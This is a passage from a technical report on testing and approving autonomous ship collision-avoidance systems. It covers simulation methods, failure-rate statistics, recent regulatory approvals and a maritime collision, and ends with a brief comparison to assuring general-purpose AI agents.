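Meyer, Larsen, Vaaler, Krasowski and their colleagues obtained all these results in simulation. The recorded traffic makes the encounters more realistic, but the recorded ships cannot respond to the own ship. A real crew might slow down, sound the horn or call on the radio, and might react to an unusual manoeuvre by the own ship.

Perception is probably the largest step. All four projects gave the software exact velocities for other ships, which on the water it would have to estimate from radar, cameras or the position reports that ships broadcast. At 3,560 metres, a 2-degree error in the other ship's course moves its predicted position at the crossing point by about 90 metres. That is tolerable in the worked example, but near the boundary between two rules the same error can change the own ship's duty from turning to standing on.

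Krasowski and Althoff mention that researchers have already tested a conventional controller, which repeatedly optimises its planned route without a learned policy, in real-world experiments with two other vessels. They propose a real-world test bed as future work for their own policy. A first real-world test of the NTNU policies would be fairly easy, because the simulator imitates a real model supply ship that is only 1.255 metres long.

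Early trials of this kind would include too few encounters to establish a collision rate, but they could test the assumptions behind each guarantee, which takes much less data. Developers could compare estimated positions and velocities with accurate measurements, time how long the ship takes to start a commanded turn, and record how sharply other vessels turn when they give way. A single vessel turning harder than the filter or the emergency check allows for would show that the assumed limit is wrong.

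## Testing collision avoidance in simulation

A few days at sea can show that an assumed limit is wrong, but developers need simulation to learn how a controller handles traffic in general, and they can't simulate every encounter. Describing one other ship takes four numbers: two for its starting position, one for its course and one for its speed. Three other ships take twelve. Trying ten values of each would produce a trillion encounters, which would take about 32 years to simulate at a thousand per second. Including wind, current or faulty radar would add even more.

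Testers therefore need a method for choosing encounters. The right method depends on whether they want to find out if the controller can fail or estimate how often it will, because encounters chosen for one purpose are usually poorly suited to the other.

### Scoring each run

In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022) look for failures. They write each requirement in signal temporal logic, which is designed for measured quantities such as distance and is related to the formal language that Krasowski and Althoff used for COLREG. A program can then give every simulated run a *robustness* score, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not, and whose size shows by how much.

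The score for "the distance is always at least 525 metres" is the smallest value of (distance − 525) during the run. The score for "the ship turns at least 20 degrees at some point in the first 130 seconds" is the largest value of (turn − 20) in that time. If both must hold, the run gets the lower of the two scores.

The crossing encounter from the previous section, with the two cargo ships, gives these results. Each margin is divided by its own requirement to make metres and degrees comparable:

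| Manoeuvre by the own ship | Closest distance | Distance score | Turn in first 130 s | Turn score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early turn at the lower rate | 800 m | 0.52 | 27° | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Early turn at the higher rate | 1,190 m | 1.27 | 41° | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Late turn, at 1,200 m | 459 m | −0.13 | 0° | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The scores show that the first manoeuvre passes by a smaller margin than the second, which a simple pass or fail would not reveal. Similar encounters therefore deserve a closer look. But the scores depend on the chosen scaling, and with a different one, the distance could have determined the first row's score instead of the turn.

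### Choosing the next run

The scores feed a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested encounter and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar encounters get similar scores. A common form sets the correlation between two scores to

*ρ* = exp(−*δ*²/2*ℓ*²)

where *δ* is the difference between the two encounters and *ℓ* is a length that controls how quickly the similarity fades. Before any runs, the model expects a score *m*, give or take a standard deviation *s*. After one run with score *y*, its prediction for another encounter is

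*m* + *ρ*(*y* − *m*), with a standard deviation of *s*√(1 − *ρ*²)

Close to a tested encounter, *ρ* is almost 1 and the uncertainty almost disappears. Far away, the model falls back on its initial guess.

Suppose that only the angle between the two ships' courses varies, from 60 to 120 degrees, and that the score is the margin in metres. Let *m* and *s* both be 100 metres and *ℓ* be 20 degrees. The testers have run the two ends of the range and found margins of 150 metres at 60 degrees and 60 metres at 120 degrees. For two of the untested angles, the model calculates:

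| Angle | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96° | 90 m | 85 m | −50 m |
| 115° | 62 m | 25 m | 21 m |

The predicted margin is smaller at 115 degrees, but the uncertainty there is fairly low. The next run is at 96 degrees, where the lower limit is lowest and a violation is still quite possible. If the ship violates the requirement, the search stops and the developers have a specific encounter to study. If not, the program updates the model's predictions and continues until the lower limit is above zero everywhere. Torben and colleagues similarly direct their search towards encounters with low predicted scores or high uncertainty, and stop when they have covered the whole range to the desired confidence or found a violation.

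One study used temporal logic and Gaussian processes to test a collision avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel in simulation. The system was required to keep a safe distance, complete its mission and comply with COLREG. The method verified requirements in a feasible time and found violations that testers would have struggled to find by hand or by brute force. Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, later used the same combination to verify a different ship controller.

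"Verified" here means less than mathematically proven, because the confidence depends on the assumption that similar encounters produce similar scores. That assumption can fail where a small change in the encounter changes the controller's decision. If a policy passes behind the other ship at 100 degrees and ahead of it at 101, the score may drop suddenly, and a model with a length *ℓ* of 20 degrees will smooth over the drop. A neural network could also fail in a band only two degrees wide. Testers can shorten *ℓ*, which requires many more runs, or add runs wherever the controller changes its decision. The number of runs also grows quickly with each additional parameter, so the method suits a well-defined family of encounters better than all maritime traffic.

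### Where the encounters come from

Someone still has to decide which kinds of encounter to test. Recorded traffic can supply examples, since ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but nearly all of these records show routine navigation. In *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios*, Sun, Zhao and Fu (2026) trained a generative model on a year of AIS tracks from the Singapore Strait to produce new tracks along the same routes. Their program pairs the new tracks, shifts one track in each pair in time, and keeps the pairs in which the ships come dangerously close. The resulting head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters are rare in the records, but each ship moves realistically.

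The tracks come from ships that were not reacting to each other, so the method reproduces dangerous encounters but not how the other crew would respond. Each encounter also has only two ships. Frey, Kargén and Varró (2024), in *Automated Scene Generation for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, instead generate encounters among three to six vessels from a model of the rules. They can deliberately produce the awkward case in which a ship has to give way to one vessel and stand on for another. In busy channels, a ship that poses no threat at the start may still block the water the tested ship needs to manoeuvre. *Sequential multi-ship encounter scenarios for testing automatic collision avoidance systems* proposes a way to generate such cases.

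Accident reports are another source of test scenarios. Lee, Namgung and Kim (2025), in *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms*, built a test set from real collisions and varied the ships' roles and positions. In some of the encounters, ships change speed or cannot apply the rules strictly. Collisions between crewed ships are a good guide to which encounters crews find difficult, but a neural network may fail in encounters that no crew would find hard.

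Researchers also use standard benchmarks to compare controllers. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), for example, adapts cases from the Imazu benchmark, and its controller stayed more than 550 metres from other vessels in both encounters it presents. Public benchmarks have a weakness as approval tests, because developers can tune or train a policy on the same cases that will be used to test it.

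### Opponents that learn

Testers can train the other ships to cause collisions instead of choosing encounters in advance. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between NTNU, DNV and SINTEF, does this with reinforcement learning. The learned policy steers two ships by placing up to five waypoints for each, with a turn of at most 30 degrees at each waypoint. The reward favours courses that intercept the tested ship but discourages abrupt turns, because a collision with a ship that swerves wildly would prove little. The method needs no access to the controller's internals, so a manufacturer could keep its design secret.

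The tested controller dealt with threats one at a time, a known weakness. In 100 traffic situations, the trained ships caused 68 collisions. In some of the other situations, they were too slow or too far away to reach the tested ship. Training took about five and a half days on 64 processor cores, which is practical for a manufacturer but too long to repeat often.

To decide which of these 68 collisions show a fault in the controller, a reviewer would have to check whether a competent master could have avoided each one, since a determined opponent may leave no way out. The 68% rate is not an estimate of how often the controller would collide in real encounters.

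### How many clean runs are enough

Estimating how often a controller fails takes a different set of runs, drawn at random from the conditions the vessel will meet. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one such encounter. The chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

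To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, so they need about 47,000 runs in total. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a ship that meets twenty others a day would still have a failure about every 500 days, so an Administration may require a much lower rate for collisions than for minor breaches of the rules.

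The runs have to be independent. Repeating one encounter with a deterministic controller adds no new evidence. Encounters selected by a Gaussian process or a trained opponent don't count either, because they are not a random sample of traffic.

Random sampling spends most of its runs on easy encounters, but testers can correct for this by dividing traffic into classes. Suppose that 1% of encounters are hard, for example because three ships meet in a narrow channel. A random sample of 30,000 contains only about 300 of them, which limits the failure rate in hard encounters to 1 in 100. If the testers instead run 30,000 ordinary encounters and 3,000 hard ones, all without a failure, the limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Weighted by how common each class is, the overall limit is

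0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1.1 in 10,000

with at least 90% confidence, since each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong. For 10% more runs, the testers know ten times as much about the encounters that matter most. The 1% has to come from real traffic on the route, and this is a better use of AIS data than replaying individual tracks.

### Why retraining restarts the count

The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same throughout. Suppose a policy completes 29,000 clean runs and then collides. The developers retrain it until it handles that encounter, then complete another 1,000 runs without a failure. They cannot pool these results as about 30,000 runs with one corrected failure, because the first 29,001 runs tested the policy before it was retrained. The 1,000 runs of the retrained policy only limit its failure rate to 3 in 1,000.

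Repeating the test after each retraining raises the chance that a policy passes by luck. A policy that fails once in 10,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 runs. If the developers retrain it twenty times without improving it, and take a fresh test each time, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An Administration should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one that passed, and set a stricter limit if there were many.

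Reusing the old encounters can be just as misleading. Sitorus and colleagues altered their controller to turn to port, the wrong direction in a head-on meeting, instead of starboard. Opponents trained against the original caused 68 collisions with it but only 19 with the altered version, which made the altered version look far safer. After the opponents trained against both versions, they caused 55 collisions with each. Most of the apparent improvement came from using opponents trained to exploit the original's weaknesses.

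Developers can also use a search for failures to improve the policy during training, as in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025). This is sensible, but the final test then needs a different search, because the policy has already learned from the failures the first one found.

### What makes a simulator credible

All these numbers come from a simulated ship. Classification societies have guidance on how far to trust a simulation, including a DNV recommended practice on simulation models. The American classification society ABS (2024) scales the checks to the risk of relying on the model. A simulator used to decide whether a ship may sail without a watch officer needs much more checking than one used to compare early designs.

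The most direct check, comparing the same manoeuvres in the simulator and at sea, also shows how much extra margin to demand. Suppose that, in 20 paired trials, the ship passes the other vessel 15 metres closer at sea than in the simulator on average, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 25 metres. If the requirement is 525 metres, a simulated run that passes at 545 metres has met it. At sea, the same encounter would break it about 42% of the time, assuming the differences follow a bell curve. To be 95% sure, testers need a simulated distance of

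525 + 15 + 1.645 × 25 ≈ 581 metres

and a little more in practice, since 20 trials give only a rough estimate of the spread. This is another advantage of a robustness score, because testers can compare it with the simulator's error, which they can't do with a pass or fail.

A simulator also needs realistic sensor errors. Researchers from DNV and NTNU tested a conventional controller that repeatedly optimises its route (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, 2025). They added random errors to the other ship's position and ran each encounter 1,000 times at each level of error. In a crossing, the average passing distance fell from 358 metres with perfect information to about 330 metres once the errors had a standard deviation of 8 metres or more. In a head-on meeting, it fell only from 374 to about 365 metres,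 and this took larger errors. A test with perfect sensors, or with head-on meetings alone, would have missed most of the effect.

The errors also made the ship change course more often, although COLREG calls for a few obvious manoeuvres. The same experiment can find the largest error at which the ship still passes at a safe distance, which can then be a requirement for the sensor supplier. But the simulated errors were independent random noise, which the researchers acknowledge they did not base on measurements from real sensors. Real radar can also miss a ship altogether, or show one that isn't there.

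The behaviour of the other ships is the hardest part to simulate. Ships that hold their course make the traffic too predictable, ships replayed from recordings don't react to the tested vessel, and trained opponents are more hostile than real crews. Løvoll and colleagues built their simulator so that every ship can have its own sensors and collision avoidance system, which would let them respond to each other. In the published tests, though, the other ship sailed in a straight line. Whichever model testers use, they should compare it with how real crews respond, for example how early crews give way and how often they fail to.

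### What happens on the water

In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation policy entirely in simulation and ran it on a real 17-tonne vessel without further training. They believe this is the first successful trial of its kind on a vessel of that size. During training, they varied the sensor readings, the transmission of commands and especially the ocean current, so that the policy could not rely on one version of the simulator. The policy also received a history of recent observations, from which it could infer how the vessel was drifting.

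The researchers then tested two weaker versions at sea. The policy trained without the random variation steered an oscillating path and handled real disturbances poorly, which they attribute to overfitting to the simulator. The policy without a history manoeuvred erratically and collided, even though a program was blocking headings that it calculated to be unsafe. That program assumed straight-line motion, which did not describe a heavy vessel with a lot of momentum. Sea trials can reveal both faults within a few runs.

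The trials were less demanding than real service. The coastlines and fixed obstacles were simulated, although the policy also had to account for real vessels nearby. The vessel kept to 10 knots, and an operator on board could take over at any time. In simulation, the full policy reached its goal in 93% of runs in one scenario and 90% in the other. For the sea trials, the researchers show the vessel's tracks but report neither a success rate nor how far the tracks differed from simulated ones. The trials therefore show that a policy can transfer from simulation to the sea, but not how much its simulated failure rate would change there.

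Testers can also move from simulation to real vessels in smaller steps. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) pairs a simulator with a model ship in a tank, where researchers have tested a docking controller with safety guarantees. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels Integrating Simulation and Physical Vessels* combines a real vessel with simulated traffic, so tests include the real hull, engines and delays, but collisions with the simulated ships cause no damage. Testing of conventional controllers is more advanced, and *Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance* reports North Sea trials of one in challenging encounters.

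### How much to rely on simulation

The MASS Code does not let simulation replace full-scale tests, so the question is how much of the testing to do in simulation. The main argument for doing more is that sea trials take too long. At twenty encounters a day, 30,000 encounters would take more than four years. Løvoll and colleagues add that ships are often built for one job, so there is no large fleet of identical vessels to collect experience from, as there is with cars. They conclude that the only viable way to test enough is to combine a modular design, real trials and extensive simulation. DNV has a commercial interest in this view because it offers a simulation platform for the purpose, but that doesn't affect the estimate of time at sea.

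The main objection to simulation testing is that more runs cannot reveal a failure caused by something the simulator leaves out. Suppose heavy rain makes the radar show false ships in one encounter out of 1,000, causing the controller to turn into real traffic. If the simulator has no rain, the controller could complete 30 million clean runs and still fail at sea once in 1,000 encounters. To have a 95% chance of seeing the problem, developers would need about 3,000 real encounters, or 150 days at twenty a day. A learned controller is more vulnerable to this problem than a conventional one because it may have trained in the same simulator and adapted to its errors.

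If nobody has measured the simulator's error, an Administration gains little by asking for 300,000 simulated runs instead of 30,000. It would do better to ask for sea trials of the encounters with the smallest simulated margins, where developers can stage them safely, and to have the developers record their predictions before each trial. If the ship repeatedly passes closer than predicted, the developers have to correct the simulator and repeat the simulated runs, even if the policy hasn't changed.

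## Autonomous vessels and systems that have been approved

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Japan's transport ministry approved autonomous navigation systems on four working ships. The officials and engineers involved have explained their tests in public, so it is fairly clear what evidence the ministry accepted. Elsewhere, most public information comes from short announcements by manufacturers, some of which a classification society or an authority has confirmed.

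### Japan's four ships

The four ships belong to the second stage of MEGURI 2040, a programme that the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charitable foundation, pays for largely because coastal shipping is running short of seafarers. Japan reported on this stage to the IMO in May 2026, and the IMO committee noted the information without assessing it. The Nippon Foundation (2026) describes the ships and their routes, and the foundation's announcement of March 2026 gives the inspection dates:

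| Ship | Type and size | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger ferry, 942 gross tons, 500 passengers | Across part of the Seto Inland Sea | December 2025 |
| Genbu | New container ship, 5,689 gross tons | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Cargo ship for vehicles, 11,413 gross tons | Hitachi to Kushiro | March 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship, 749 gross tons | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

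Two operations centres on shore support the ships. One is a permanent building near Kobe, and the other fits in a trailer so that it can move after a disaster.

All four approvals came before the MASS Code took effect, under national rules that the ministry completed in June 2025. Midorikawa (2026) explains these rules on the ministry's behalf in *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* and describes four steps. Inspectors examine the design, then the equipment before installation, then the installed system. A ship that passes these three steps gets a certificate as an "initial-stage" autonomous ship, on which a person takes part in every task the system performs. The fourth step is an inspection at sea in normal service, after which the ministry issues the full certificate.

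The ferry passed the first stage in July 2025 and the second in December. The full certificate lets the crew operate the system without its developers present, according to *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026) by NYK, the shipping group that leads the project.

### An examination by sea captains

Part of the inspection tests the *planner*, the program that chooses a route around other ships. *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) describes this test, which the Japan Ship Technology Research Association organises. A fast simulator gives the planner complete and accurate data about the surrounding traffic and records what the planner does.

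The planner meets one other ship in 13 of the 84 basic scenarios and two in 67. The remaining four involve a change of direction. Further scenarios add shallows, fishing boats and shipping lanes, reproduce the waters where the ship will sail, or draw on past accidents.

The simulator calculates 13 measures for each run, such as the smallest distance to the other ship and the fastest turn. Kokubun gives no pass marks for any of them. A panel of experienced mariners watches animations of the runs and decides whether the planner broke a rule or did something unacceptably dangerous. If they can't decide from an animation, they watch the encounter again from the bridge of a ship-handling simulator. The panellists must have handled ships of a comparable size in similar waters and have a background such as pilot, accident investigator or maritime instructor. They may not work for the same company.

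This is a practical answer to the equivalence problem described in the first section, because competent masters can recognise bad seamanship even though nobody has measured how safely they avoid collisions themselves. They can also judge encounters among three ships, which Krasowski and Althoff left out of their formal rules. For example, a planner fails if it tries to pass between two approaching ships, or if it avoids the first in a way that leaves less room to avoid the second.

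The test is weak statistical evidence. Even if the 84 basic scenarios were a random sample of traffic, passing all of them would only put an upper limit of about 3.5% on the failure rate. The scenarios are more like a driving test, which samples the situations a driver has to understand but doesn't measure the driver's accident rate.

The panels assessed planners for the four ships eight times, and the planners had passed all eight assessments by March 2026. The published schedule lists requests and passes but not failures, so it doesn't show whether any developer had to revise a planner and try again.

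The participants' comments point to further weaknesses. The developers asked the organisers to avoid cases where experts disagree about the same result, which suggests that this happened. The panel's chair wanted each basic scenario to include a version in which the other ship behaves unexpectedly and corners the tested ship. The inspectors also asked for the experts' views on what a cornered ship should do. A planner's choices matter most when its ship is cornered, and the basic set apparently includes few such cases.

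### Seeing, docking and staying aboard

Because the simulator supplies perfect data, the panel judges only how the planner acts on correct information. Inspectors check the system's awareness of its surroundings separately, in simulation or with the real equipment. According to Midorikawa, they also confirm that the system can detect whether it is within its ODD, enter a fallback state and let a person override it. Neither Midorikawa nor Kokubun gives a required detection rate for the cameras.

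The crew covers part of this gap. Japan's transport ministry (2025) states in its notice of the ferry's certificate that crew members are always on board for now, and that they handle the radio and watch for lights and shapes. Vessels display these lights and shapes to show, for example, that they are trawling. One of Kokubun's examples of failure is crossing directly behind a fishing boat that may be trawling. The planner can avoid this only if it treats every fishing boat cautiously or if someone recognises the signal, which is the crew's job on the ferry.

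Automatic docking has a separate test. The developers write scenarios for leaving the berth, passing through the harbour and berthing, combine them with disturbances, and show in simulation that the ship follows the planned route. This test suits a conventional system that plans a track and then steers along it. A policy like the one for Trondheim harbour plans no track, so its developers would have to propose a different criterion, such as a speed limit for each distance from the quay.

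Public descriptions of the ships' autonomy vary. The Nippon Foundation compares the ferry to a "Level 4" self-driving car, which needs no human intervention in designated conditions. The classification society ClassNK (2026) gave Genbu the notation AUTO-Nav2(All) on 3 April 2026. The "2" means that people supervise the system while it is in use, and "All" means that the notation covers every phase of a voyage, including berthing. ClassNK has a higher level, at which people should not normally need to intervene, but did not award it to Genbu. The two descriptions are compatible if a ship can complete a passage by itself while somebody watches.

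Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the project, told NYK that the system is not designed for hands-off operation around the clock, and that people should step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes unstable. Under his concept, "the bridge is unmanned, while personnel remain on the vessel".

The plan is nevertheless to reduce the crew. A coastal cargo ship of Mikage's size normally has six people for navigation watches, two at a time. Kuwahara expects the system to replace one person in each pair, leaving three watchkeepers, and expects the chief engineer to move to a centre on shore. This would save labour, but it would also change the consequences of a failure. At present, a second person on watch can notice what the first has missed. Under the plan, the one remaining officer would have to supervise the software, work the radio and watch for signals at the same time.

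An approval also covers jobs that the navigation software never did, such as fighting fires, and a smaller crew leaves fewer people to do them. In October 2025, Genbu's crew rehearsed the response to an engine-room fire with six people, to see whether they could close the ship's openings and prepare to release carbon dioxide within about ten minutes. JSTRA, the association that ran the panels, warns that the result holds only for the conditions of the drill. The ship was in port, and other seafarers from the project could help if needed.

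### HiNAS Control, from a report to type approval

HiNAS Control is a navigation system made by Avikus, a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai. Its progress over three years follows the order of approvals described in the first section:

| Date | What Avikus received or began |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | DNV design verification report, and approval in principle from the Liberian ship registry |
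| September 2024 | Under way: DNV system qualification |
| June 2025 | DNV type approval design certification |
| April 2026 | DNV type approval |

DNV itself describes the 2023 decisions. Avikus (2024) announced the qualification work jointly with DNV, and Avikus quotes DNV's regional manager when announcing the final type approval. The later steps therefore have some support beyond the manufacturer's own claims, though DNV's public statements give few details of the tests.

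According to Avikus (2025), DNV's June 2025 certification confirmed that the design of HiNAS Control follows the guidance on decision support, collision avoidance and navigation functions in the 2021 edition of DNV's guideline. Every concept in that edition has a person keeping watch, and DNV likewise describes the system as assisting navigators and reducing their fatigue. A ship with HiNAS Control can steer around traffic by itself, but the type approval doesn't entitle its owner to remove the officer keeping watch. Removing the officer would require a decision by the flag state, and the only Liberian decision in this record is the early one from 2023.

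*Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* (Payne, 2026) reports that the system combines perception, decision-making and control, and bases collision avoidance on COLREG. DNV calls the system AI-based and says it uses AI and augmented reality to combine data from different navigation tools. Neither account makes clear whether the manoeuvre is chosen by a trained network, an optimisation program or written rules.

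Avikus had more than 500 orders by April 2026. A navigation product can collect experience across hundreds of different ships, so Løvoll and colleagues' point that ships have no large fleets to learn from applies less to it. If 100 of the ships were in service and each met 20 others a day, together they would have 30,000 encounters in 15 days.

As in sea trials, Avikus would have to classify takeovers and count encounters separately for each software version. It would also need to know how often officers chose not to use the system, since they might switch it off in the hardest traffic. Even so, DNV or a flag state could ask for these records, which would cost much less than new sea trials.

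### A controller between the autonomy software and the machinery

In November 2025, the Australian shipbuilder Austal received DNV's approval in principle for its AROS Platform Controller, a component that does not navigate. The name resembles that of DNV's notations, but an approval in principle for a component is not a notation for a ship. Marine Business News' *Austal Australia reaches key milestone* (2025) shows DNV's regional president and Austal's head of research marking the award at a naval exhibition in Sydney.

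The controller sits between the navigation software and the engines, rudders and other machinery. According to MarineLink's *Austal Receives AiP for Autonomy Controller* (2025), it passes information in both directions and constantly checks the systems' health. It also verifies that each request is valid and safe, and that the vessel is still within its Operational Design Domain and Operational Envelope.

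On the example ferry, a separate controller could do more than block commands that break the speed limit for a given distance. If the network's computer froze and kept repeating its last command, the controller could notice that the timestamp was old and start the fallback. And if a thruster overheated, the controller could report that the ferry had left its ODD, which the network might never have learned to recognise. (MarineLink does not list Austal's actual checks.)

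As with a safety filter, a reviewer can read the rules behind such checks, and the evidence for them remains valid when the developers retrain the network.

But a controller that has data only on machinery cannot determine whether a manoeuvre is safe. A turn of 20 degrees to port is a valid rudder command, but it may still take the ship across another vessel's bow. To reject it, the controller would need traffic data and some version of COLREG, as Krasowski and Althoff's rule checker has, but it would then depend on the perception system it was supposed to be independent of. Austal's controller can probably reduce the harm from bad machinery commands more reliably than the harm from bad decisions about traffic.

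In the system that Austal displayed, components other than Austal's controller handle perception and decision-making. According to the *Australian Defence Magazine* article *Greenroom, Austal team on maritime autonomy*, the Perth firm Greenroom Robotics supplies both a camera system called Lookout+ and the navigation software. DNV's approval in principle applies to Austal's controller, so it is not evidence that either of Greenroom's products works, and it does not cover a particular ship or crew. Austal intends the controller for vessels that are lightly crewed, optionally crewed or uncrewed.

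### A Norwegian vessel with nobody aboard

Operators on shore control Reach Remote 1, which does survey and inspection work for the offshore industry. During sea trials, they controlled it from a temporary centre on a support ship. WorkBoat's *Kongsberg delivers first Reach Remote USV* reports that a centre in Horten, Norway, was to take over afterwards, and that Kongsberg Maritime, the main contractor, would add remote and autonomous functions step by step as the technology matured.

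The Norwegian Maritime Authority gave permission in stages to Reach Subsea's uncrewed surface vessel. The vessel began commercial work in April 2025 with a support vessel nearby so that people could observe it, according to WorldPorts' *Reach Subsea’s USV Begins Fully Remote Operations Without Support Vessel*. In October, after about six months of supervised work, the authority allowed it to operate without the escort. Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025), a notice to the stock exchange, states that DNV supplied technical validation and that the permit began the "final phase towards full certification".

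The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency then reviewed the vessel's concept, risk management and verification, and found it at least as safe as IMO rules require, according to Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce's *Reach Subsea receives Letter of Approval for UK operations*. This applies the principle of equivalence to an uncrewed vessel. For a sister vessel, Reach Remote 2, Australia's authority issued a certificate of survey covering both the vessel and its operations centre, as Offshore Energy's *Reach Subsea cleared to operate in Australian waters* reports. Including the centre makes sense because a failure there can leave the vessel without a master.

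These approvals are better evidence that authorities accept remote operation, even with an empty bridge, than that they accept a learned controller in place of a navigator. People still make the important decisions, though remotely, and none of the public accounts describes a trained network that steers the vessel.

### Where learning sits in these systems

The four cases divide the work as follows:

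| System | Perception | Choice of manoeuvre | People retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGURI 2040 ships | AI image recognition, with radar | Planners from several developers, methods undisclosed | Crew aboard, support from shore |
| HiNAS Control | AI-based | Follows COLREG, method undisclosed | Navigator on watch |
| Austal's controller | Done by a separate camera system | Done by separate navigation software | Depends on the vessel |
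| Reach Remote 1 | Method undisclosed | Remote operators, with autonomous functions added gradually | Operators on shore |

All the learned components identified in the record are in perception. For example, NYK says the MEGURI system uses AI image recognition and automatic analysis of radar targets to assess the situation, then plans how to avoid collisions as a separate task. ClassNK also reviews situation assessment and avoidance planning as separate subsystems.

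Learned systems are easier to accept for perception than for steering, partly because labelled images make perception easier to test. Another reason is that if a camera system misses a ship, the radar or a crew member may still detect it, whereas only a safety filter or an officer who intervenes in time can stop a bad manoeuvre.

A search of public records found no approved vessel that uses an RL policy to steer. Manufacturers say little about their methods, though, so one may exist. Kokubun describes the Japanese planners only as "avoidance algorithms", so a developer could in principle have trained one of them.

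Nothing in Kokubun's test would exclude a learned planner. The simulator sends the planner traffic data and receives a route, and the panel judges the result regardless of how the planner produced it. ClassNK's document review would be harder to pass, because developers also have to submit a design specification and records of the development process. They need a procedure for managing changes too, which would have to cover retraining.

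The number of scenarios is a bigger obstacle. A neural network's behaviour between tested encounters is harder to infer, so a panel would want to see far more runs. The simulator can produce 30,000 runs, but the captains cannot watch that many. If each takes five minutes to judge, 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, compared with seven hours for 84 scenarios.

Kokubun expects a program to soon take over judging encounters with one other ship, once the association has collected enough decisions from expert captains. That would make large tests practical. It might also add a weakness, because the captains' past decisions concern planners that mostly behave as ships usually do. An RL policy may do something odd that no captain has judged, and a program trained on the captains' decisions might give it a low score or, worse, a high one. A sensible compromise would be to have the program judge every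 run and have captains review the unusual ones and a random sample of the rest.

### The accident record

Official investigations could show which of these assumptions fail in service, but few so far have involved autonomous vessels. The most relevant is the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) investigation into a collision at a North Sea wind farm on 19 September 2025 between the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend and X-18, an uncrewed survey vessel. Iceni Legend can carry twelve passengers and three crew, according to Riviera's *UK Government starts investigating CTV, autonomous vessel collision*. No final report was available as of early December 2026. Investigators will have to establish whether software or a remote operator was controlling X-18 before the collision can support any conclusions about autonomy.

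A confidential report to CHIRP, a British safety programme for seafarers, may concern the same accident, though it names neither vessel. In CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, the crewed vessel was reportedly heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew did not see the uncrewed vessel, which lay low in the water. The uncrewed vessel sank immediately.

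If this account is right, the crewed vessel failed to see the uncrewed one. Most tests examine the reverse, requiring developers to prove that their system detects other ships. A small uncrewed craft also has to be easy to see, or be ready to act as if nobody has noticed it. A stand-on vessel that waits for a fast vessel to give way has little time left to act, since a crew transfer vessel at 25 knots covers 500 metres in about 39 seconds.

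In a sinking like this one, the logs that the MASS Code calls for would go down with the vessel if they were stored only on board, so small uncrewed craft should send them ashore continuously. For a policy like the Trondheim one, this takes about 560 bytes a second, which even a slow satellite link can carry.

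## What this suggests for assuring general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a model that carries out open-ended tasks with tools such as a web browser, email account or payment system. Its developer trains it once, and many customers then give it different jobs. Some developers and researchers want to assure agents the way older safety-critical industries assure their equipment. Shipping is a useful test case because the MASS Code already sets requirements for software without prescribing how to build it.

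Suppose that the company that runs the example ferry also hands its purchasing to an agent. The agent reads suppliers' emails, compares quotes, orders fuel, spare parts and life jackets, and pays about thirty invoices a day. It differs from the docking controller in almost every respect that matters for approval:

| | Docking controller | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Nine numbers | Emails, web pages, contracts and its own earlier notes |
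| Output | Five thruster commands | Messages, orders and payments |
| Length of a task | A few minutes | Hours or weeks |
| Who trained it | The ferry's developers, for this ferry | An outside company, for customers in general |
| Success | Contact at no more than 0.20 m/s | Good value, without breaking the law or misleading anybody |

### A domain that somebody has to enforce

The ferry company can declare an operating domain for the agent, such as forty approved suppliers, a list of permitted goods and a limit of €5,000 per order. A program outside the agent can check orders against all of these limits.

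The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued for this approach in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She proposed extending the Operational Design Domain from automated driving to AI systems generally, because analysts need to know the conditions of use before they can identify the hazards. This is a good reason to assess an agent separately for each job. A ferry company can list the ways ordering life jackets might go wrong, even though nobody could list everything that might go wrong with a model whose use is unspecified.

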